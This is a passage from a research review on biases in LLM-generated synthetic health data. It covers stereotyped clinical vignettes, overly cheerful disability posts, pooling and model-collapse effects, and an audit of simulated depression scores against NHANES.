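The first remedy is of little use to health researchers, because names don't signal that a person is blind, bipolar or depressed. A detailed life history seems more promising, provided the diagnosis is only one fact among many.

### Patients who fit the stereotype

Researchers can check clinical vignettes, short patient descriptions used for teaching or testing, for bias more directly than opinions because they can compare the vignettes with national statistics. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for patients with each of 18 conditions. They ran ten prompts 100 times each per condition, producing 1,000 patients for each.

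Of the 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in GPT-4's vignettes, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women have a higher risk of the disease, but the vignettes included almost no one else. Among patients whose gender GPT-4 specified, 97 percent of those with rheumatoid arthritis and 96 percent of those with multiple sclerosis were women. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally underrepresented, except in vignettes about hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were overrepresented.

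The researchers tried to correct this bias with instructions. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference. Telling it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every condition, regardless of how common the condition was in those groups. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 hardly mattered either.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which generate a chain of reasoning before they answer. The two models wrote 36,000 vignettes about American patients. The researchers counted an error as large if a group's share differed from the published figure by more than 20 percentage points.

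| Model | Median excess of Black patients | Conditions with a large racial error | Conditions with a large gender error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zack and colleagues) | 15 points | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 points | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 points | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A 20-point error in a group's share of patients can more than double the group's apparent relative risk. In the researchers' example, 40 percent of American HIV patients are Black, but a model generates text in which the share is 60 percent. If Black people make up 13 percent of the population, the true share implies that their risk is about 4.5 times that of everyone else, while the generated share implies that it is about 10 times that of everyone else.

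Two vignettes from the same group shared about a third of their words on average, and fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs were near-duplicates. A researcher who checked only the wording would have concluded that the dataset was diverse.

In a sample of 20 vignettes, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included phrases such as "more prevalent in" when it chose a patient's race, but no percentages. Choosing this way would produce the most likely group almost every time. The sample is too small to establish how often this happens, but it fits earlier research described in *Sample What You Say* (2026), which found that models that can state a distribution correctly still keep giving the same answer when asked to draw from it.

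Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 140,000 synthetic health records. The records came from seven open models with 1.8 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and covered 20 diseases, including mental disorders. Men make up 52 percent of Americans with hypertension but 96 percent of the hypertension patients in records by Llama 2 13B. A model can produce this gap without a strong stereotype, because favoring the likelier option will turn even a slight majority into almost everyone.

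Larger models wrote more complete records but had larger demographic biases. Averaging across models can hide these biases. The seven models underrepresented Asian patients by only 0.8 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation was 12 points.

A model's bias can also leave a group out of the text it generates. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of personas in 41 occupations, found exaggerated gender differences and almost no Black workers in the middle range of occupations. Those who did appear were concentrated in a few stereotyped roles.

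Sharoff and colleagues examined both who the patients were and what the models wrote about them. They combined age, gender, sexuality, ethnicity, diagnosis, medication, risks and treatment history into 12,960 patient stories, and had each model write four kinds of document about every story. Llama mentioned marijuana 25 times for White British patients and 1,189 times for Afro-Caribbean patients, although the two groups' stories differed only in ethnicity.

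The researchers generated twice as many Afro-Caribbean stories because they included a separate version for first-generation immigrants. After adjusting for that, Llama mentioned marijuana about 24 times as often in the Afro-Caribbean stories as in the comparison stories, and cocaine 3.6 times as often. But at most 3.4 percent of Llama's documents about Afro-Caribbean patients mentioned marijuana, so a clinician who read 20 of them would probably notice nothing wrong. Mistral's adjusted ratio for marijuana was only 1.5, so the size of the bias depended heavily on the choice of model.

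### Personas and posts compared with people's own words

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared generated self-descriptions with real ones. The researchers asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day", and collected 756 answers. They created 1,512 matching personas with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, using four prompts that ranged from one giving only race to one giving race, age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

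People of every race mostly wrote about work, family and things they liked. The models' most distinctive words for Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage", and for Black personas "resilience" and "jazz". *Marked Personas* (2023) had already found that earlier models' use of "resilience" was concentrated in descriptions of Black women and other women of color.

On a measure of how much the texts differed in meaning, personas scored 1.62 with race alone and 1.71 with the full profile, compared with 1.91 for people. The extra details closed about a third of the gap. These scores are higher than the paper's formula allows, so only the comparisons between them are informative. With race alone, White personas scored 1.68, but Asian and Native American personas scored only about 1.1.

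The generated texts were also more cheerful. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48.

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, examined this excess cheerfulness in text about illness and disability. They collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums on disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and depression. Three annotators checked that the posters were describing their own disabilities. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral then wrote 1,080 posts as people with the same range of conditions. Each prompt asked for a social media post in which the persona introduced themselves and, for example, shared the day's emotions or asked the community a question.

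Software classified 53 percent of the real posts as negative in sentiment, and between 96 and nearly 100 percent of each model's posts as positive. The researchers also ran a classifier trained to detect signs of depression.

| Source of posts | Signs of moderate depression | Signs of severe depression |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.2% | 0% |
| Mixtral | 0.3% (one post) | 0% |
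| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% |

One sixth of the generated posts were supposed to come from people with depression, about the same proportion as in the Reddit sample. The classifier found no sign of depression in any of the 60 such posts from GPT-4o mini. Words that set the real posts apart included "pain", "doctor", "job" and "unemployed", while "journey", "grateful" and "community" were more typical of the generated ones.

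The prompts probably account for part of the difference. People who introduce themselves on social media tend to be upbeat, whereas many of the Reddit users had come to a forum for help. Bombieri and colleagues could have separated the effect of the prompts from the model's bias by asking disabled people to write posts from the same prompts, but they did not. Still, people's tendency to introduce themselves cheerfully hardly explains why 60 posts by depressed personas showed no sign of depression.

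### Two opposite errors

The vignettes and the Reddit comparison show models erring in opposite directions. Models exaggerate differences between groups, as when nearly every sarcoidosis patient they describe is a Black woman, and they understate distress, which makes all patients seem better off than they are. A single text can contain both errors. The word "resilience," for example, both marks the writer as a member of a minority and presents hardship as a success.

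LLMs exaggerate stereotypes mainly because of their training text and the persona prompt. The training text includes outsiders' descriptions of a group, which contain the stereotype, and the persona prompt leads the model to apply it to every topic. Preference training can then make a common association nearly universal in the output.

Preference training and safety measures are probably the main reason models sanitize distress, since their original training text contains plenty of despair. Research that Bombieri and colleagues review offers some support for this. Older models without this training, such as BERT and GPT-2, gave more negative or toxic scores to sentences that mentioned disability. Later research found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about disability more positively than earlier models, which the researchers attributed to efforts to remove bias. A direct test would compare one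 model's responses to the same depression prompt before and after preference training.

Models do not always remove distress from the text they generate. In *MyMentorLLM* (2026), which describes software for training psychotherapists, simulated patients with major depression expressed marked sadness and little positive emotion in all seven test conditions. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), generated patients showed too much distress. They gave neutral replies 18 percentage points less often than people trained to play patients, and expressed fear, disgust and sadness five to seven points more often.

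These results make sense if the diagnosis works like any other persona label. A model prompted to play a depressed patient in a clinic sounds sad in reply after reply, just as a model prompted to speak as a blind person keeps mentioning sight. Actual depressed patients spend much of an interview discussing appointments, medication and sleep in a neutral tone. A prompt for a social media post does less to elicit signs of illness, so habits from preference training dominate.

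Simulated patients tend to recover predictably, even when they are openly distressed. *PSI-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of simulated patients with depression, found that they varied less than people, moved through the stages of therapy faster and shifted uniformly from negative to positive emotion. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) described a simulated client in distress as too agreeable, shallow and grammatically polished. A dataset of such conversations could contain a realistic amount of sadness at the start of each one but hardly any patients who fail to improve.

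### Whether newer models are less biased

The vignette studies give no sign that exaggeration has declined. Docking and colleagues found large racial errors in more conditions with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 than Zack and colleagues had found with GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 made as many large gender errors as GPT-4, and o3-mini made slightly fewer. The two studies used somewhat different prompts, so the increase in racial errors is less certain than the lack of improvement. All three models predate those now on sale, which may do better or worse.

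In general research on variety, *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) cites evidence that the most advanced models remain much less diverse than people, especially after extensive preference training. Better reasoning does not solve this, because choosing the most probable patient, though sensible when answering a diagnostic question, is the wrong way to build a sample.

The evidence on sanitized distress is mixed. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human mix of emotions, and the older Mixtral was furthest from it. But the virtual patients had clinical roles, so the result does not show what a newer model writes when a prompt leaves the illness in the background, as in the Reddit comparison.

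With any model, researchers can draw each sarcoidosis patient's race and gender at random from published statistics and put them in the prompt, rather than leaving them to the model. The proportions will then be right, but the content may still be wrong. Sharoff and colleagues fixed patients' ethnicity in advance, and Llama still added marijuana to the Afro-Caribbean records.

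## Whether the bias grows when the text is used

People who warn that generated text "amplifies bias" can mean three different things. The first is that the text reproduces a bias the model already had, such as the excess mentions of marijuana in Llama's notes about Afro-Caribbean patients. There is strong evidence that models do this. The second is that pooling the text with human data moves a result away from the truth, an effect that follows from arithmetic. The third is that repeated training on generated text makes each new model more biased than the last, and the evidence for this is mixed.

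### Pooling generated and human answers

Suppose a researcher adds $m$ generated answers to $n$ human ones. As before, $p$ is the true share of patients who would name a certain stressor and $q$ the share among generated answers. The synthetic share of the mixture is $s = m/(n+m)$, and the bias of the pooled estimate is

$$(1-s)\,p + s\,q - p = s\,(q-p).$$

In pooled data, the bias equals the synthetic share multiplied by the gap between generated and human answers. It therefore never exceeds the generator's own bias, but it approaches that bias as the researcher adds more generated text.

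In an invented example, 20 percent of patients would name a particular stressor, and 40 of the 200 people interviewed do. It appears in 35 percent of the LLM-generated answers. If the interviews are pooled with 1,800 generated answers, the synthetic share is 0.9, and the bias of 13.5 points raises the estimate to 33.5 percent.

| Generated answers added to 200 human ones | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval |
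|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 14.5–25.5% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 20.1–29.9% |
| 1,800 | 33.5% | 31.4–35.6% |
| 19,800 | 34.9% | 34.2–35.5% |

With a hundred generated answers, the interval already narrowly misses the true value. Adding more generated text narrows the interval around the generator's figure. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) attributes this to standard methods, which assume that every observation is a genuine draw from the target population. When real and generated data are mixed, these methods give intervals with the wrong coverage and too many false positives. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proves that a valid interval built from simulated answers must be wide enough to cover the gap between people and the model, however many answers the researcher simulates.

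Pooling can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose the 200 interviewees include 135 White and 17 Black patients, and 20 percent of each group would name the stressor, but 35 percent of the generated answers name it for either group. If the researcher adds 118 generated answers so that the Black group also reaches 135, the estimate rises to 33 percent for Black patients but stays at 20 percent for White patients, whose data include no generated answers.

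According to *Plausible but Not Valid*, simulated respondents also answer related questions too consistently, which inflates the correlations between their answers. A team that uses such data to decide how many people to recruit will recruit too few. If the true correlation between two symptoms is 0.2, a study needs about 194 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If generated pilot data put the correlation at 0.3, the team would recruit about 85 people and have less than a 50 percent chance of detecting the true correlation.

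Even an unbiased generator can cause false positives if the researcher analyzes its output as if it were real data. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (2023) tested this with tables of artificial records generated by fitted models. The usual formulas understated the uncertainty about the average age, so a test designed to give false positives 5 percent of the time gave them more often. For neural networks, the problem worsened as the datasets grew, and a published correction did not solve it. A fitted model copies the chance errors in its limited sample into every record it generates.

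Pooling does help when the gap is small. Let $V$ be the variance of the human estimate and $d$ the gap $q-p$, and suppose the researcher generates so many answers that their random error is negligible. If the generated figure gets a weight of $w$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-w)^2 V + w^2 d^2,$$

which is smallest when $w = V/(V+d^2)$. For 200 answers and a true share of 20 percent, the typical error of the human estimate is 2.8 points. With a gap of 2 points, the best weight is two thirds, and the typical error falls to 1.6 points. With a gap of 15 points, the best weight is 3 percent, and the error barely changes.

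Researchers need to know the gap between synthetic and human answers, which they can measure only with human answers. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) describes a method that limits both the number and the weight of synthetic answers so that the intervals stay valid. Researchers can also use human answers to correct the generated ones. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that this reduced bias from between 24 and 86 percent to below 5 percent in two surveys.

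In general surveys, the gaps between synthetic and human answers appear to be large. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared answers from six language models with the World Values Survey. The average of two people was more accurate than the synthetic data in 60.8 percent of cases, and a sample of 16 people was clearly more reliable. These results may not carry over from questions about values to questions about illness, but a team with 200 interviews would probably gain little from adding synthetic data unless its model is much better than these six.

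### Training once on a mixture

The effect on a classifier or another trained model is harder to predict, because a model doesn't simply average its training data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real data mixed with text that the same model had generated, which made up 0 to 50 percent of the mix. Most of the generated text came from prompts that deliberately introduced a bias, but one condition used a neutral prompt.

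In matching biographies to professions, adding generated text made the model more accurate for men and less accurate for women, whatever the type or amount of bias. The added text also raised the salaries the model suggested for both genders, but more for men. For hate speech and other tasks less directly tied to the bias, however, performance generally improved when generated text made up 10 or 20 percent of the data.

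With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. Based on these counts alone, one would have expected the text to favor women. This is a warning for researchers who plan to make up for a shortage of data on depressed Hispanic men by generating more, since more examples may not make a model work better for that group.

The direction of the effect also depended on the generator. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the 89,600 real biographies used to fine-tune GPT-4o mini with generated text, the model suggested lower salaries for men and higher ones for women, and recommended more women for jobs. They suspect that developers had already trained GPT-4o mini to favor underrepresented groups. Generated text may therefore reverse a familiar disparity rather than widen it.

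### Feedback loops and model collapse

Concern about repeated training began with classifiers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) considers photo-tagging software whose users post the tagged photos online. The developer collects these photos to train the next version, so the software's mistakes become training labels. The paper shows that bias stays stable if people supply enough of the labels and the model reproduces the proportions in its training data without exaggerating them.

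The corresponding problem for generators is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare parts of the original data. Chance alone can cause this. If a symptom appears in one of every 1,000 posts and a model generates 1,000 posts, the probability that none mentions the symptom is $(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If none does, a later model trained only on those posts has no example of the symptom to learn from. Temperature settings and preference training that favor typical answers speed up the loss.

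In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) connected collapse to fairness by training chains of image generators and classifiers. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the minority group's share of the generated images eventually fell to zero. When a classifier was tested against labels from the previous classifier, accuracy looked close to 100 percent and fairness close to perfect. The problem appeared only in tests against the original data.

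He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 216,307 chest X-ray reports and had it generate new reports. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on only the generated reports, and repeated this for four generations. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and no report in the final sample mentioned a mass, nodule or fracture. In a separate test on 790 clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 after one generation and 222 after four.

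The signs of collapse differed in a larger model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B and 1,000 notes on glaucoma patients, the vocabulary more than tripled. The new words were mostly irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5 percent less frequent, so checking only vocabulary size would have wrongly suggested an improvement.

He and colleagues also report that the share of men in generated X-ray images rose from 53 to 70 percent over four generations. Their text experiments showed a loss of rare findings but did not show a growing bias against any group of patients. If the same loss occurred in text about depression, it would probably affect rare symptoms and the concerns of small groups first.

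### Fairness collapse

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) directly tested whether group disparities grow in language models. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and 27,752 biographies labeled by gender and profession, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions.

After training the model on these human biographies, the researchers ran five rounds in which it trained on biographies that its previous version had generated. The recursive regime kept training the same model, while the iterative regime started each round from a fresh copy, so only the generated text carried over. For comparison, they also trained a model repeatedly on the human biographies.

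The model generated the text in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a real biography, so on average it wrote only about half of each text. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography from a prompt that included three real ones.

To measure bias, the researchers had the model choose between a person's actual profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession $c$, let $g_c$ be the percentage of men whose profession the model identified correctly minus the percentage of women. The equal-opportunity gap is

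$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} g_c^2},$$

which is 0 if the model is equally accurate for both genders in every profession. The researchers also tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The table gives the gap in percentage points, followed by the MMLU score, for the recursive regime and the human-only comparison.

| Further rounds | Seeded text | Few-shot text | Human text only |
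|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 12.6 / 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 11.3 / 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 12.4 / 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 12.6 / 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | – |

In the seeded run, the gap rose from 13.2 to about 20 points, while perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows mainly that generated biographies are easy to predict. A developer who monitored only perplexity would have seen steady improvement and missed the widening gap.

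In the few-shot run, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost back to its starting point, but the model had not recovered. By the last round, its MMLU score was 24.6, about what guessing would achieve, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80 to 72 percent. A model that confuses professions such as attorney and paralegal may make similar mistakes about men and women, which would narrow the gap.

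Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the seeded gap widened by almost 3 points while MMLU barely changed. But the larger jump, to 20.4, came only after MMLU had dropped by a fifth. Ability fell nearly as much in the human-only run, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies probably caused much of the drop. Generated text does seem to have widened the gap, which exceeded 13.2 in all 20 rounds with generated text, across both regimes, but in none of the later rounds of the human-only run.

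Much of the change came from a few professions. In the last seeded round, attorneys, nurses and pastors accounted for more than half of the sum in the formula. At the start, the model was 9 points more accurate for female nurses than for male nurses, and this gap grew to 43 points. The paper gives a single value for each round without a margin of error, so small changes between rounds mean little.

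In the iterative regime, the gap ranged from 14 to 18 points with seeded text and from 16 to 20 with few-shot text. The text alone can therefore pass the bias to a fresh model, but the gap did not grow steadily in the seeded runs.

The experiments show that a disparity can widen while a common measure of quality improves, but not how large the effect would be in text about depression or suicide. They covered only gender and profession in English biographies, and the model was probably thousands of times smaller than the best current ones. Most health teams also use generated text differently. Like Kang and colleagues, they train a classifier only once, on text from a larger model.

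A loop is more likely to form through hospital records. According to a figure cited by He et al., 31.5 percent of American hospitals had already deployed generative AI in clinical work. If AI-written notes enter patients' records without a label, a developer who later trains a model on those records may mistake the notes for human writing.

### Evidence against steady growth

A simple calculation shows why human data should limit the bias. Suppose that each round of training adds $\delta$ points of new bias and that a share $h$ of the training data is human and unbiased. The bias $b$ then changes from one round to the next by

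$$b_{t+1} = (1-h)(b_t + \delta).$$

If $\delta$ is 2 points and there is no human data, the bias reaches 10 points after five rounds and keeps growing. If a quarter of the data is human, the bias levels off at 6 points, and if half is human, at 2 points. For a human share of $h$, it levels off at $\delta(1-h)/h$. This model is a simplification, but the bias in it depends on the same two factors that *Data Feedback Loops* identified, the amount of human data and the error that each round adds.

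Results from clinical text are partly consistent with this. He and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports per generation, varying the share of real reports. After four generations with no real reports, the model's perplexity on real text was 211.5, about 39 times the starting level. With 25 percent real reports it was 8.2, and with 75 percent it was 6.2. Increasing the number of generated reports to 25,000 without adding real ones raised perplexity further, to 346.6.

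However, making a quarter of the training data real did not restore variety. The model trained on this mixture used only 43 different words in its output, fewer than the 62 used by the model trained with no real data. Selecting the generated reports closest to real ones, and the most unusual real reports, raised the number to 93, still a tiny fraction of the original vocabulary. A health team with a mixed dataset should therefore check whether rare symptoms still appear, as well as whether the model still predicts real text.

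In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the salary gap also widened over several rounds, even though half the data was real and they mixed in fresh real biographies each time. The gap could still level off, because under the formula above, bias that starts below its final level rises for several rounds before leveling off.

Bias can also fall when a model's output is fed back to it. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, repeatedly prompted Google's Gemma 2 2B with its own output, without retraining it. Starting from 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse", they produced 6,250 instructions over three generations. One measure of gender bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting instructions had little bias and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot.

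The researchers conclude that bias moves toward a level between 0.11 and 0.13 that is characteristic of the model, but the high-bias run was still well above that range when the experiment ended. A second measure, which counts stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the low-bias run and hardly changed in the high-bias run. The results show that using generated text does not always make bias worse, and suggest that choosing a less biased generator matters more than choosing perfect starting examples.

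### Generating fairer data on purpose

Researchers may also be able to use a generator to remove bias. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, describe methods that build a fairness requirement into the generator, for example that a decision must not depend on ethnicity. The generator learns from unfair data but produces data that meets the requirement. They caution that a model trained on data that seem fair may still make unfair predictions, and that removing bias can also remove useful information.

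Kattamuri and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by pairing each gendered instruction with its opposite, such as a male nurse with a female one. This reduced the difference in a classifier's predictions for men and women by 91 percent on average. Filtering out stereotyped instructions gave inconsistent results and nearly doubled the difference in one case. Swapping gender is a reasonable remedy for occupations, but it would produce nonsense for postnatal depression and could erase real differences in how men and women describe distress.

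In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 200 records from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database, along with fairness instructions that explained which variables were sensitive and how they related to the outcome, a hospital stay of more than four days. They then trained classifiers on the records it generated and tested them on real ones.

The gap between the rates at which the classifier predicted long stays for Black and White patients fell from 0.065 to 0.001. But the classifier also became much worse at predicting who would stay long. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.644, compared with 0.851 after training on real records. A classifier whose predictions didn't depend on its input would show no racial difference, so part of the gain in fairness may reflect lost information.

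The prompt asked GPT-4o to match the real data, yet the share of Black patients rose from 18 percent in the real data to 49 percent in the synthetic data. That increase might be useful for training a classifier, but it would be a serious error in a study of who goes to the hospital. DECAF, an older method that fits a neural network to real records under fairness constraints, kept an AUROC of 0.816 and reduced the difference between groups to 0.012. It did worse than the real data on another measure, how much a prediction changes when only the patient's race changes.

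Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, point out that this kind of correction is meant to produce a distribution that differs from the real one. They propose instead that synthetic data are fair if they lose no more usefulness for one group than for another. A faithful copy meets this standard, but a generator may not, even when the original data are sound, because small groups provide fewer records to learn from and noise added for privacy can affect them more.

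The right standard depends on how the text is used. A team training a classifier can reasonably alter the mix of its training posts if it tests the classifier on real posts. But if the text is used to estimate how common depression is, a generator constrained to give women and men the same rate would remove a real difference.

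## Whether simulated patients match a real population

Researchers can use simulated patients to estimate how common depression is only if the patients' scores vary as real people's do. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four language models fill in 28,800 sets of questionnaires and compared their depression scores with those from a national health survey. Nearly every simulated patient with a high score made clinical sense. As a population, though, the simulated patients had too much depression and the wrong differences between groups, and there were no severe cases among those who could be compared with the survey.

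### How the audit worked

The depression questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which scores how often a person has had each of eight symptoms in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals run from 0 to 24, and 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression, where clinical guidance moves from watchful waiting to treatment.

Keough combined five racial categories, four gender identities (cisgender and transgender men and women), three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 cohorts. Keough described each cohort in two versions, one written like a clinician's intake form and one in the first person ("I am single"). GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 answered each version 30 times. Keough chose cheap models because a team generating thousands of patients would probably use something similar.

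The prompt told the models to base their answers on how likely each symptom was for that group in the US population, and it named federal health sources. It included the names of the questionnaires but not the questions. The models do seem able to reproduce the PHQ-8, since all four listed its items in the standard order every time Keough asked.

The benchmark was the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and examines a national sample. Keough calculated each group's average PHQ-8 score from the public data for 2005 to 2018, after checking the method by reproducing published national depression rates. NHANES does not record gender identity, so the main comparisons use only the 14,400 answers from cisgender personas.

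### One patient at a time

The DSM-5 requires low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of major depression. Keough adapted this requirement to the questionnaire, so that a patient who scores 10 or more should have answered at least 2 on one of those two items. Answers can easily break this rule because someone who answers 1 to both can still collect up to 18 points from the other six symptoms.

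Of the 9,590 simulated patients who scored 10 or more, 257 (2.68 percent) broke the rule. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Keough kept each patient's total and redrew the eight answers at random, in the proportions that the same model had used for the same group. The redrawn answers broke the rule 10.4 percent of the time. Three of the models broke it between 5 and 34 times less often than their chance rates, but GLM-4.7 did no better than chance, with a rate of 6.24 percent compared with 6.12 percent for its redrawn answers.

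A single arithmetic rule is a weak test, and no clinician reviewed the cases. But people usually check simulated patients by reading them one by one, and 97.3 percent of the depressed patients would pass that check under this rule.

### The population as a whole

The simulated scores were too high in every group that NHANES could check.

| Group | Real average | Simulated average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
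| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The low-income figure partly reflects a mismatched comparison. The personas were on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes, and real adults on Medicaid have more depression than other adults with similarly low incomes. Compared with low-income adults on Medicaid, who average 5.52, the personas score 4.21 points higher.

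Among the simulated patients, 18.2 percent reached the treatment threshold, compared with 7.5 percent of American adults. A health service that based its plans on the simulated figure would prepare for nearly two and a half times as many patients as it would get.

The scores also had the wrong distribution. Most real people report few symptoms, with 77 percent of adults scoring 4 or less and a long tail scoring much higher. More than half of the simulated patients scored between 5 and 9, a range that contains only 15 percent of adults. About one adult in 170 scores 20 or more, but none of the 14,400 cisgender personas did. Software developed on these patients would be built without data on the people who most need help.

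Choosing a different model does not solve the problem, because no model was best on every measure.

| Model | Average excess (points) | Depressed patients who break the rule | Severity band changes between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 2.68 | 6.24% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.27 | 0.55% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.82 | 0.35% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.93 | 3.32% | 39% |

DeepSeek-V3's simulated patients scored almost 5 points too high on average, but a team that checked only the share over the treatment threshold might have chosen the model, because its 9.4 percent was fairly close to the real 7.5 percent. That share looked reasonable only because 87 percent of the simulated patients scored between 5 and 9, just below the cutoff.

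### Why a single correction fails

If a model scored everyone 4 points too high, a researcher could subtract 4. That works for the overall average but not for differences between groups. Suppose groups $A$ and $B$ have true averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the model's errors are $e_A$ and $e_B$, and the researcher subtracts the same correction $c$ from both. The corrected gap is

$$(\mu_A + e_A - c) - (\mu_B + e_B - c) = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

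Applying the same correction to both groups doesn't change the gap between them, so any difference between their errors remains. In NHANES, Black adults score 0.33 points higher than White adults. The simulated scores are too high by 3.77 points for Black personas and 4.24 for White personas, so after any constant correction Black personas still score about 0.14 points lower than White personas.

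Keough's more careful estimate, from pairs of personas that differed only in race, puts Black personas 0.13 points below White ones. Its margin of error includes zero, so the models may have erased the gap without reversing it. The Hispanic–White gap also disappeared, falling from 0.24 points to −0.03. These figures are averages across the models, which differed on the Black–White gap. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini shrank it to about 0.2 points, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 reversed it.

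The simulated income gap, by contrast, was too large. Low-income adults score 2.0 points higher than high-income adults in NHANES but 4.75 points higher in the simulation. Dividing all the scores by a constant would reduce this gap but shrink the racial gaps even further. A researcher who used these patients to study inequality would find a large effect of income and almost no racial difference.

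Correcting each group separately would fix the group averages but not the shape of the distribution. DeepSeek-V3's scores average about 7.8, with a standard deviation of 1.65. If the model's average error of 4.8 points were subtracted, only simulated patients who originally scored 15 or more would still be over the treatment threshold. Because 15 is more than four standard deviations above the model's average, the correction would turn a population with slightly too many depressed people into one with almost none.

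People also belong to several groups at once, and the errors for each group do not simply add up. Keough found that correcting separately for race, gender, income and relationship status would leave errors of about 0.4 points in either direction for some combinations. These errors are small compared with the random variation in a single patient's score, but averaging over more patients would not remove them.

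Correcting the total also doesn't change which symptoms occur together. Keough calculated the correlations between the eight symptoms in each group, then measured the distance between groups' correlations. For low- and high-income personas matched on severity, the distance was 0.80, while chance would rarely produce more than 0.19. The racial differences were barely larger than chance. These results are weaker evidence of error than the scores are, because this part of the audit compares simulated groups only with each other, and symptoms may also combine differently in real rich and poor people.

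A researcher could go further and reshape each group's simulated scores to match a real survey. That would require real scores from every group, and a researcher who has those already knows how common depression is in each one.

### Two answers to the same prompt

When a model answered the same prompt twice, the two totals fell into different severity bands 35.4 percent of the time with the clinician's version of the prompt and 32.2 percent of the time with the first-person version. About one pair in five had one total on each side of the boundary between mild and moderate depression. Keough counts this inconsistency among the models' main failures.

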